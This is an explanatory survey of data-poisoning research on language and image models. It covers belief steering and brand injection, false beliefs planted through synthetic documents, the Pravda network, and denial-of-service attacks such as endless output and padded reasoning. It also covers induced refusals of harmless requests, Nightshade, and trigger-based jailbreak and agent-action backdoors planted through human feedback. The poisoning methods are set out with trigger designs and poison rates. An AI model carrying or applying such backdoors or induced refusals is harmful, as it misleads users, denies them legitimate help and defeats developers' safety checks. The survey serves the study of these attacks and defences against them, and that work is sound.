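Content injection only changes what appears in a model's answers, whereas belief steering changes what the model treats as true or better. Suppose an attacker works for a fast-food chain. Content injection would make the model mention the chain when a user asks for dinner party ideas, while belief steering would make it rate the chain's food above a rival's. The steered model should still favour the chain if the user rewords the question or asks for something that involves the comparison only indirectly, such as a plan for cheap meals on a road trip.

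A text search is enough to detect injected content. To measure belief steering, a tester needs a claim c and a set Q of questions whose answers depend on it:

> target damage = share of answers to Q that agree with c after poisoning − the same share before

Q should include questions that never mention the claim, because a model can memorise a sentence and repeat it without ever using it.

Either effect can occur without the other. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, researchers trained a model to mention McDonald's. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast-food chain. When asked for famous Swedish companies, it listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea. A text search counts both answers as successes, although the first is bad advertising and the second is a false statement of no particular use to the attacker.

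### Writing a brand into the training answers

The method behind these answers is called AutoPoison:

1. Take an ordinary instruction from a fine-tuning dataset.
2. Have a separate language model answer it in a way that includes the brand.
3. Add the answer to the training data with the original instruction, leaving out the request to include the brand.

The poison is clean-label in that each response is fluent and still answers the question. The researchers fine-tuned three models from OPT, an early family of open language models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They used a dataset of 52,000 examples and poisoned between 1% and 10% of them. They tested the models on human-written instructions from a different collection and measured the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's.

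This share rose with the amount of poison, and the larger models were more susceptible. The researchers link this to the larger models generalising better. A cruder attack, which inserted "at McDonald's" at random places in existing answers, had less effect. Among three models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Llama mentioned the brand about equally often when up to 5% of the data was poisoned, while the newer Llama 2 did so less often. With only three models, it is hard to tell what made Llama 2 more resistant.

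The attack also worked with an obscure restaurant name, an invented brand called "Snake Emporium" and a link to a YouTube video. The invented brand had the strongest effect. The model reproduced the link exactly and described it as whatever suited the question, such as a recipe or a video about planning a first date.

The researchers found almost no loss of general ability. Their fluency tests, which showed little change, are more informative than their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.36% on MMLU with 10% poison and 25.39% without it. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and neither version showed much knowledge that poisoning could have reduced.

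### Advertisements that carry over to other subjects

AutoPoison's training examples show the behaviour in the answers. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) puts it instead in the reasoning traces, which are the working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers often download collections of traces to teach a model to reason. The attacker changes only the traces, not the questions or the correct final answers.

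In the main experiments, the researchers altered ten organic chemistry examples in a set of 1,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on the whole set. They then asked the model 100 questions of a kind absent from the training set.

| Attacker's goal | Test questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | Study materials for organic chemistry | 79% |
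| Claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend NordVPN, a privacy service | Online privacy | 69% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Online privacy | 22% |

The original model showed none of these behaviours. In the first two experiments, the poisoned model did not show them on unrelated topics either.

The altered chemistry traces mentioned the product openly, for example by comparing a chemist's care with reagents to the care needed with research data online. The model learned to bring up the product when a user asked about privacy, although the product appeared only in chemistry problems in its training data.

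The first and third goals are content injection, and the other two are closer to belief steering. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the distorted concepts succeeded less often because they had to compete with correct information from pretraining. The way success was measured may also contribute, since a model can fit a recommendation into almost any answer about privacy but has little opportunity to make a particular mistake when answering some questions.

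Letting the model reason for longer did not affect the advertising. The distorted concept became less common when the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, as the model began to correct itself, but it returned at 4,096 tokens and above. Further training on clean reasoning data reduced the advertising's success rate only from 81% to 80%.

The poisoned model also did better than the original on standard tests, for example 88.2% instead of 78.0% on a set of mathematics problems. The gain probably comes from the dataset as a whole, because the original model had not trained on any of these reasoning traces. Test scores stayed about the same when the researchers varied the share of poison. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the gain gives developers a reason to adopt the poisoned data, but a developer choosing between the clean and poisoned versions would see little reason to prefer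 either.

The attack succeeded most often in programming. After training on 20,000 coding examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model used an unverified software library instead of the genuine one in 98% of its answers to a certain kind of request. An attacker who published malicious code under that library's name could then get it onto users' computers.

### Changing how a model treats a name

Some attackers want the model to write negatively or positively about a particular person or company. An early example is *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), in which a poisoned dialogue model wrote negative sentences when it encountered the phrase "Apple iPhone".

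In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned training data so that models treated a chosen phrase as positive or negative, even on new tasks. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten classification datasets, five of which they had poisoned. They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as detecting insults or judging product reviews.

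In most runs, the researchers tried to make the model treat "James Bond" as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive. With correctly labelled poison, the figure was 55.6%. When the researchers reversed the goal and made the name negative, the error rate was 81%. They could also make the model treat "this talentless actor" as a positive phrase. The smallest model made less than half as many errors as the 3-billion-parameter one.

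The poisoned model makes these errors when classifying texts written by other people. In one example, it did not detect a threat in a sentence saying that anyone who likes James Bond films deserves to be shot. This does not show that the model would praise the films if a user asked about them. Each test text has a correct label, so the attack is best described as a subpopulation attack on a language model used as a classifier.

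Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, studied what a model writes about a topic in its own answers. They defined the goal with a "virtual prompt" p, an instruction that the model follows on certain inputs although nobody has typed it:

> for x about the chosen topic: M(x) = the response to x with p added
>
> for any other x: M(x) = the response to x

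For example, p might tell the model to describe Joe Biden negatively. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions about Biden with answers written under that instruction, and the instruction itself never appears in the data. The researchers put 520 such examples into the 52,000 used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, and asked it 200 new questions about each topic. This table gives the share of answers that another model judged to be negative about the topic:

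| Topic | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt | Teacher model told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 34.5% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 22% | 32% | 34% |

Both attacks used the same number of poisoned examples, but AutoPoison's were based on random instructions, most presumably unrelated to the topic. Examples about the topic worked much better. For Biden, 52 such examples were enough to make 40% of the answers negative.

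The last column shows results for the model that wrote the poisoned answers, when the researchers openly told it to be negative. These results are a rough upper limit, because some questions ask for plain facts, such as whose vice president Biden was. The attack came close to this limit on every topic.

Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the pretraining data contained less about it than about abortion. The invented brand in the AutoPoison experiment also fits this explanation. But the teacher's results vary between topics in the same way as the poisoned model's, so the differences may come from the test questions or from how strongly the teacher slanted its answers.

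A tester who checked answers about Biden could have noticed the attack, because the average quality score of those answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The score on general instructions only fell from 5.1 to 5.0. Removing low-quality training examples stopped the attack in most cases. Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its tone.

This experiment still does not show whether the model prefers other politicians to Biden, because the test covers only questions about him. *ToxScreen* (2026) has a similar limit. It describes an attack that makes a model negative about a named person, and counts only answers that discuss that person as successes.

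Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, come closer to testing a preference. They planted a liking for a person, country or religion through training answers that did not openly mention it, then asked the model in 50 different ways to name its favourite. They also asked for its least favourite, which is a useful control because a model that simply says a name more often would give that name in answer to both questions.

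When the target was Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 6% on Gemma-4-12B. Models trained on clean data scored zero. However, the attacker had supplied all 20,000 training examples. In a separate test, the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so a few such examples in a large clean dataset would probably have little effect.

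### How deeply a model can hold a false belief

The most thorough tests of planted beliefs come from research on editing models' knowledge, which some researchers hope to use for AI safety. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways to make a model accept a false claim: stating it in a prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. For the third method, another language model wrote news articles, textbook chapters and other documents as if the claim were true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

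They needed both the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document to stop the model from mentioning the claim in answers to unrelated questions. Without these precautions, an attempt to steer beliefs also caused unwanted content injection.

One of the false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested how deeply the model held such beliefs in three ways:

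- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? It might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness.** Does the model stand by the claim under pressure? In one test, the researchers told it that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
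- **Internal representation.** Does the claim look like a true statement inside the model? A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, tries to tell true statements from false ones.

Synthetic documents did well on the first two tests unless the claim was absurd. Prompting passed the first test, but the model often stopped making the claim when challenged. Direct editing did poorly on every test. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on beliefs planted with documents. In one case, the model's response included the common advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

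More plausible beliefs held up better. The researchers tried 24 false claims, ranging from invented events set after the model's training data ended to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model given the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

Tests of the model's internals had similar results. An ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to find planted falsehoods. It caught most of them but missed every invented event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

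*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also finds that a belief is firmer when it is in the model's parameters than when it is in the prompt. It compares 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt contains. The models that relied on the prompt gave up their belief more easily when someone argued with them.

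These tests do not show whether the model really believes anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role, or may hold the "belief" only in some contexts. A user who follows the model's wrong baking temperature will burn the cake either way. But the distinction affects how many settings the harm occurs in, because a model that is playing a role may drop the role when the setting changes.

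Slocum and colleagues also had far more control than most attackers. Their false documents made up half of the fine-tuning data, and they did not train the model on clean data afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons survived such training, but most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded. In Graf and colleagues' most natural format, which looks like ordinary text instead of a chat, the poison moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model 18.2 percentage points towards the attacker's brand. Supervised fine-tuning removed this effect completely.

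The two poisons were also very different. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short questions and answers about each pair of brands, whereas Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents and found that this variety helped the belief generalise. A small amount of varied poison might therefore last longer than repeated questions and answers.

False medical beliefs are an obvious concern because they could injure people. A 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, cited in *Puppets or partners?* (2026), concludes that medical language models are vulnerable to data poisoning. A slightly wrong dose would be a plausible error, closer to the baking temperature than to the law of gravity. If Slocum and colleagues' findings carry over to medicine, it would be harder to dislodge than an absurd error.

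### Does the Pravda network poison chatbots?

The best-known real case of suspected belief steering is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, summarises the allegations. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. Later investigations found that it published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming". In an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez in 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers.

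The audit result does not show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them through a web search. Only the training route counts as data poisoning, because a search leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A company can block a website from its search results at once, but a false belief in the parameters may last until the company retrains the model.

The one-third rate applies to questions about stories the network is known to spread. Most people rarely ask about these stories, so the rate does not measure how often ordinary users see propaganda.

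A competing explanation is that the chatbots repeated the network's claims because of data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that a search mostly finds unreliable ones. If a propaganda site invents a story about a village that no newspaper covers, its own articles may be the only search results. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites a reply to the grooming theory with the question "LLMs grooming or data voids?" in its title. If the data-void explanation is right, the network doesn't need to influence training, and chatbots should repeat its claims mostly on obscure subjects.

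Researchers could test whether the false claims came from training or web search by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the claims disappeared, they came from search. Dates help too, because a model cannot have learned a story in training that appeared after its training data ended.

The training route is possible in principle. If each of the 3.6 million articles had 500 tokens and all of them entered a training set of three trillion tokens, they would make up 0.06% of it. Graf and colleagues tested a range that includes this share, but they used all of their poison on one pair of brands, while the network spreads its articles over many stories and languages. Developers also remove duplicates and low-quality pages.

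Graf and colleagues estimated how much outside text gets through this process, using comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a comment about a 0.13% chance of entering the training data. The Pravda network has its own websites, so it doesn't need pages with comment sections, but developers can also exclude it by blocking a list of addresses, as TildeOpen's developers did.

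The training route could be more effective than these numbers indicate, for two reasons. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily dominate the available text in a language with few web pages. And the most durable false beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' work concerned recent events that nothing in the model's training data contradicted, as is true of much invented news. Neither point shows that the Pravda network has changed any model's beliefs. On the evidence so far, live search explains the audit result at least as well.

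### Classifying a preference that every user sees

Researchers have used several names for attacks that change a model's answers without a trigger phrase. Yan and colleagues call theirs a backdoor, but concede that it is strictly a "targeted" attack in the terminology of Cinà and colleagues, because the topic activates it. They call AutoPoison "indiscriminate" because its effect can appear in any answer.

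A planted preference for HP printers resembles a subpopulation attack, because it affects every user but only when they ask about printers. An attack that makes the model mention McDonald's in answers on any subject targets the whole distribution of ordinary inputs.

Under NIST's definitions, both the printer preference and the McDonald's attack are integrity violations, because the model remains available but produces the output the attacker wants. The McDonald's attack looks like an availability attack, but the advertiser wants the model to stay useful, because people will stop reading the advertisements if they stop using the chatbot.

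Subpopulation attacks are usually defined by the errors they cause, so the term fits a planted false fact better than a planted preference for one brand over another, which can't be right or wrong.

### Where marketing ends and poisoning begins

Companies have long published material that praises their products, and language models train on much of it. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* compares content injection to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher in search results. An attacker could poison fine-tuning data to make a chatbot send people to a certain website.

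If a printer company writes honest product pages for its customers and a model later learns to favour its printers, that is a side effect of marketing, because the company did not publish the pages to change the model. But if the company uses bots to post fake customer reviews on thousands of other websites so that models will learn from them, that is clearly poisoning.

A company might publish thousands of accurate pages that no customer will read, purely to influence future models. This is harder to classify because it meets the broad definition of data poisoning, but many people would call it aggressive marketing.

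A narrower test is whether the developer would keep the text after learning who wrote it and why. The fake reviews clearly fail, and so would most propaganda from networks of sites posing as separate news sources. The accurate but unread pages might pass, depending on the developer's policy. Truth alone is a poor test, because a sincere blogger can be wrong about printers without attacking anyone, and a company can post accurate praise under many false names.

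The developer may also want the bias. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes that a model's owner could use the same method to sell advertising. This is not an attack on the training data, because nobody has deceived the developer, but users may receive the same answers. Yan and colleagues add that an owner who wants to sway public opinion has a reason to use training data instead of a hidden prompt, because users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt.

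## Denial of service and induced refusal

In computer security, a denial-of-service attack stops people from using a system, usually by flooding it with requests. At least four goals of poisoning attacks on generative models fit this description, though researchers do not use the name for all of them:

- The model produces gibberish when a trigger appears in the prompt, as in the pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues.
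- The model keeps writing until the system cuts it off, or reasons for much longer than a question needs.
- The model refuses harmless requests, on every subject or only on chosen ones.
- The model gives the wrong output for one concept. For example, an image generator draws a cat whenever someone asks for a dog.

Unlike the victim of a classic availability attack, a model with one of these faults may still do well on a standard test.

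### Output that never ends

A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. Computation and waiting time grow with the length of the answer, so a model that fails to stop can use a lot of both on one short question. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that an attack that causes this can get past filters designed to stop floods of requests, because each request looks normal.

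In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tried simply asking for long output. They gave seven models 125 requests, such as to repeat a word 16,000 times. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens.

The researchers suspected that this limit came from the fine-tuning data. Every example answer finishes with the end token, so a model fine-tuned on answers no longer than about 2,000 tokens learns to stop by then, even if its pretraining data included much longer documents.

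To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepted. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth showed the assistant repeating something many times. The longer they made this example, the longer the model's answers became when a user asked for repetition. With the longest version, answers to 100 such requests averaged 16,384 tokens, the most the model could produce. After training on ten ordinary examples instead, the average was 489. The attack cost less than $1, and the quality of answers to ordinary prompts did not change.

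The poisoned model repeated whatever the user asked it to repeat but ignored the requested number of repetitions. Its answers to other requests, such as counting or writing a long article, did not get longer, so the longest training answer does not set a single limit for all tasks. The form of the poison also matters. When the poisoned example was a long article, the model wrote only 1,433 tokens on average, even when given the same instruction. Gao and colleagues conclude that regular patterns work best.

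The one poisoned example made up a tenth of the training set, and the attacker also supplied the other nine. The attacker planned to release the model as a custom chatbot and then send it the requests. The experiment does not show that one poisoned example would have the same effect among thousands in another developer's data.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker publishes a model that writes endlessly after a trigger phrase. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data and left the end token off the poisoned answers. With ordinary answers, this made little difference for three of the four models. With answers that repeated a word, counted upwards or followed a similar pattern, triggered output averaged about 3,000 to 9,700 tokens. In tests on one model, repetition reached about its full effect once the poisoned answers were longer than five tokens. A model can therefore learn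 to exceed the usual length from short examples, if they follow a pattern with no natural end and lack an end token.

An attacker who also changed the training procedure to penalise the end token got output at or near the length limit, but this goes beyond data poisoning. The researchers also attacked coding agents, which write programs and run them. In every test, the agents responded to the trigger by writing a program that loops forever.

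### Overlong reasoning

Endless repetition is easy to spot. Attacks on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, try to waste as much computation while keeping the final answer correct. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, write the goal roughly as:

> choose D_p to maximise the average of 1[answer unchanged] × (length of reasoning with the trigger / length without it)

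The trigger is an oddly formal request to check the reasoning. The attacker has another language model write a long, fluent passage that adds nothing, and puts it before the correct reasoning in the poisoned examples. The researchers poisoned between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning data. In the main tests, the trigger made reasoning 7 to 18 times longer on the competition problems in MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times longer on the school-level word problems in GSM8K.

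Liu and colleagues' description of the final answers as consistent applies mostly to the larger models. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trigger changed accuracy by between −8% and +5%. With the longest passages, it reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 82% for the smallest model and 86% for one with 7 billion parameters, which users would notice.

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose how much computation to waste. The trigger is a repeatable word, and each repetition in the training data comes with one more unnecessary round of checking. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, reasoning averaged 254 tokens without the trigger, 704 with the word once and 859 with it twice.

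The extra checking also made this model more accurate, at 45%, 61% and 64% respectively. The original reasoning in the fine-tuning data rarely exceeded 500 tokens, so fine-tuning may have taught the models to think too briefly, and the attack may have partly undone this. A provider would still pay for the extra tokens, though they were probably not all wasted.

### Higher costs without a trigger

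A backdoor of this kind uses extra computation only on requests that contain the trigger. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one version of Gao and colleagues' attack multiplied generation time by 9.5 when every request contained the trigger, but multiplied total time by only 1.9 when a tenth of requests did.

Wang and colleagues' own attack affects every request. A model usually writes a common word as one token, but it can also write it as several smaller ones. They collected a model's own answers, split them into more tokens than usual and fine-tuned the model on the result. Four models then used on average 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens as their text needed. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.9% to 80.4%. Splitting the text as finely as possible raised the token count to 4.1 times normal but reduced accuracy to 72.4%.

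Users see normal text. Five detection methods together flagged 18% of the poisoned model's answers, compared with 22% of the original model's. By contrast, a check for repeated phrases alone caught every answer from the endless-output attack. None of the five methods compared the number of tokens in an answer with the number its text should need, which is how the researchers measured the attack. A provider that made this comparison would find the problem immediately.

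The attack suits a dishonest contractor who fine-tunes a model for someone else. An attacker who can only contribute text could not carry it out, because the developer's software would split that text into tokens in the usual way.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and an attacker can exploit this ability to make them refuse ordinary ones. AutoPoison, the method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* that also made models mention McDonald's, has a version for this goal. Its poisoned answers explain why the assistant cannot help with an ordinary question.

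The researchers counted "informative refusals", which decline the request and give a reason, rather than apologies, because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. GPT-3.5 judged the responses. With the same poison budgets as in the McDonald's experiment, the three OPT models learned to refuse questions they had not seen in training, and the medium-sized one, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned fastest. When asked how to fix an air conditioner, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to the device. When asked which US state is the largest, it said that it could not browse the internet.

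For comparison, the researchers trained models on a fixed message saying that the assistant could not follow the instruction. As they added more of this poison, the number of informative refusals fell, but the models were not necessarily refusing less often. The measure counts only refusals that give a specific reason, and the fixed message gives none.

A model can memorise a fixed message and produce it regardless of the question, but to imitate varied refusals it has to learn to fit an excuse to each new question. The fixed message is also easier to notice. With 10% poison, it lowered the smallest model's score for how closely responses relate to their instructions from 0.68 to 0.58, while AutoPoison's varied refusals lowered it only to 0.67.

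Attackers can also make a model refuse only when a prompt contains a trigger. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) suggests using a trigger phrase that might appear in a prompt template, such as "follow the instructions". If a company's software adds that phrase to every prompt, all its customers would get refusals, while a developer who tested the model without the template would see none.

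### Refusals caused by a safety classifier

A chatbot may also refuse because a separate classifier has labelled the user's request unsafe. An attacker who poisons the classifier can block harmless requests without changing the chatbot.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that keeps a classifier up to date with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. A language model writes variations on each new jailbreak, and the classifier trains on them as examples of unsafe requests. The researchers tampered with some of the jailbreaks so that harmless text entered the training data labelled as unsafe.

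With at most 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier wrongly flagged up to 88% of ordinary requests. The attack could also be much narrower:

- When the researchers targeted multiple-choice questions, the classifier flagged all of them, whatever the subject.
- When they targeted one of five academic subjects, it flagged an average of 78% of harmless questions on that subject and 4.7% on others. For professional law, the figure was 98%.
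- When they targeted the name "ChatGPT", it flagged 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and less than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

Without poison, the classifier flagged almost none of the harmless test questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could use the narrow attack against a competitor, and that providers are less likely to notice it than general overblocking. The broad attack could instead be used to push a provider into making the classifier less strict to reduce false alarms, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

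Induced refusals are harder for users to recognise when ordinary models also refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. Ordinary models refused 12.2% of the requests, and the model with the strongest focus on safety refused 19.5%.

### Nightshade: one concept at a time

Nightshade is a tool that changes artists' pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed that even a huge training set contains few images of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the concepts they checked each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. An attacker who targets one concept only has to compete with the images of that concept and closely related ones.

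The simplest attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The attack needed 500 to 1,000 such pairs to work well, and anyone who looked at them would see the captions were wrong. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog and a correct caption. It makes small changes to the picture until its features resemble those of a generated picture of a cat, much like the feature collision attack on classifiers.

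About 100 of these images were enough to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, and 50 succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The attack also affected related concepts, so users couldn't avoid the problem by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky".

For three of the four models tested, the researchers further trained a finished model on 100,000 new images. A set of 100 poisoned images is about 0.1% of that new data, though a far smaller share of the billions of images that such models may have trained on. With a model trained from scratch on a million images, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The existing models had learned from an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on that much data, an attacker would need almost 20,000 poisoned images per concept.

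Attacks on many concepts can also damage the whole model. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each lowered the quality of pictures of unrelated subjects below that of a 2017 image generator. Although an attack on one concept resembles a subpopulation attack, 250 of them together amount to an availability attack. But this took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, or a fifth of the new data.

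### Protection, and how to remove it

Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade as a deterrent. Website owners can ask crawlers to leave their pictures alone, but nothing forces AI companies to comply. If some of the pictures might damage a model, companies have a reason to respect these requests or pay for a licence. Unlearnable examples are only meant to make pictures useless for training, whereas Nightshade is meant to harm models trained on them.

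Artists adopted Nightshade quickly. People have downloaded it and the related tool Glaze more than 8.8 million times, according to the website of LightShed, a project that removes the protection these tools add.

Shan and colleagues tested several filters, which missed many of the poisoned images. Two caught only 47%. The researchers added that a better filter would still serve artists, because a company that discards every Nightshade image is no longer training on the artists' work.

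Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, undermined both points. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could make as many poisoned images as they needed to learn what its changes look like. Their system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and could also remove the poison, so a company that uses it doesn't have to discard the images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of the changes, and considers less regular ones as a possible remedy. As with unlearnable examples, the company has the advantage because it can develop its response after seeing how the protection works.

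### Who notices, and who loses access

Validation usually exposes a classic availability attack, but a model poisoned to reason at excessive length can pass an accuracy test, and the provider may first notice the attack in its computing costs. Induced refusals lower those costs, since a short refusal takes less computation than a full answer, and the provider may learn of them only from complaints or lost customers.

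Nightshade's effects are obvious to anyone who asks the model for the affected concept, but they are expensive to repair. Shan and colleagues say that the developer may have to return to an older version of the model. Training the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000.

A failure that needs a trigger can count as a violation of availability or of integrity, depending on the definition. In Cinà and colleagues' scheme, it is always an integrity violation, like any other backdoor. Under NIST's definition of availability, the classification depends on whether other people lose access.

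Someone who types a gibberish trigger into their own chat spoils only their own answer, but someone who hides it in a hospital's documents stops the doctors from using the model. The second case is also an integrity violation because the attacker chose the model's output.

Endless output can affect other users even when only the attacker types the trigger, because the long answers occupy processors those users need. Gu and colleagues stress in their survey of latency attacks that a slower model does not always make the service fail. The result also depends on spare capacity, length limits and how the system handles late answers. A provider that normally used half its capacity could just about absorb the 1.9-fold increase that Wang and colleagues measured, but one that used 70% could not.

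### Blocking the reuse of web pages

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a publisher could protect its articles with a gibberish trigger, but this works only if the chatbot's model has already learned the backdoor. Anyone else who discovered the trigger could also use it. A competitor could post it in the comments under the publisher's articles, or on any other site.

*Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025) proposes that site owners add text to a page to discourage language models from reusing the page's content after retrieving it. The method doesn't require influencing training data or changing a model's parameters, so it is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads acts as an instruction, rather than poisoning. Its effect depends on how each model responds to the added text.

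Attackers can use retrieved text in a similar way. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker documents", which jam systems that look up documents before they answer. A blocker document can stop a system from answering a question that other people's documents would have answered, whereas a publisher's notice is meant to protect the publisher's own page.

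## Disabling safeguards and directing an agent's actions

Some attackers want a model to answer requests it should decline, the opposite of induced refusal. This goal exists only because developers train models to refuse, since a model straight from pretraining has few refusals to remove. When developers give models tools, attackers can also try to control an agent's actions as well as its text. An agent is a language model whose output other software carries out, for example by running a command or editing a file.

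Let x be a request that the model normally declines, and T(x) the same request with a trigger added. The two goals are then:

> compliance: the model fulfils T(x) but still declines x
>
> agent action: the agent takes an action the attacker has chosen if the trigger appears in anything it reads, and otherwise does the user's task as usual

A compliance attacker has to keep the model refusing harmful requests that lack the trigger, because a model that fulfilled every harmful request would fail an ordinary safety test. The attacker types this trigger, but an agent's trigger is more likely to be in a file or web page the agent reads.

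### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers train language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then answers many prompts and learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers. When a prompt contains the trigger, this person votes for the more harmful answer. The attacker wants the reward model to learn two opposite rankings:

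> without the trigger: reward(safe answer) > reward(harmful answer)
>
> with the trigger: reward(harmful answer) > reward(safe answer)

"Universal" means that the trigger should work on any harmful request, including ones on topics absent from the poison.

The researchers altered part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73% of test pairs with the trigger. That share fell to 42.5% with 0.5% poison, or 212 comparisons, and to 28% with 5%. On pairs without the trigger, the share stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

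The language model was much harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, the trigger led to harmful answers only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. One likely reason is that the attacker cannot write the model's answers. The model has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the reward model can reward it, and with 0.5% poison only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

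Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor when the model went through the final stage of training twice, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when the poisoned data covered only one topic, such as murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr measured harm by scoring the answers with a clean reward model, not by counting fulfilled requests. Several of their sample answers only agree with the user in a few words and don't give the competent instructions a criminal would want.

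They concede that 5% might be impractical. The attack also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages of training and does not check the labels. A developer could make the attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers. Filtering out harmful text would not help, because safety data is supposed to contain harmful requests.

An attacker who can supply example answers has a more direct route. Rando and Tramèr did not get a backdoor that worked on new topics from supervised fine-tuning alone, but Souly and colleagues later planted one that way. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues report in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that GPT models remain vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data even when moderation systems protect them.

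### Why the same goal failed from pretraining

When Zhang and colleagues tried to plant this behaviour through pretraining data, it did not persist after post-training. Their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, training on safety data may have removed the behaviour, or example chats may have been the wrong form of poison.

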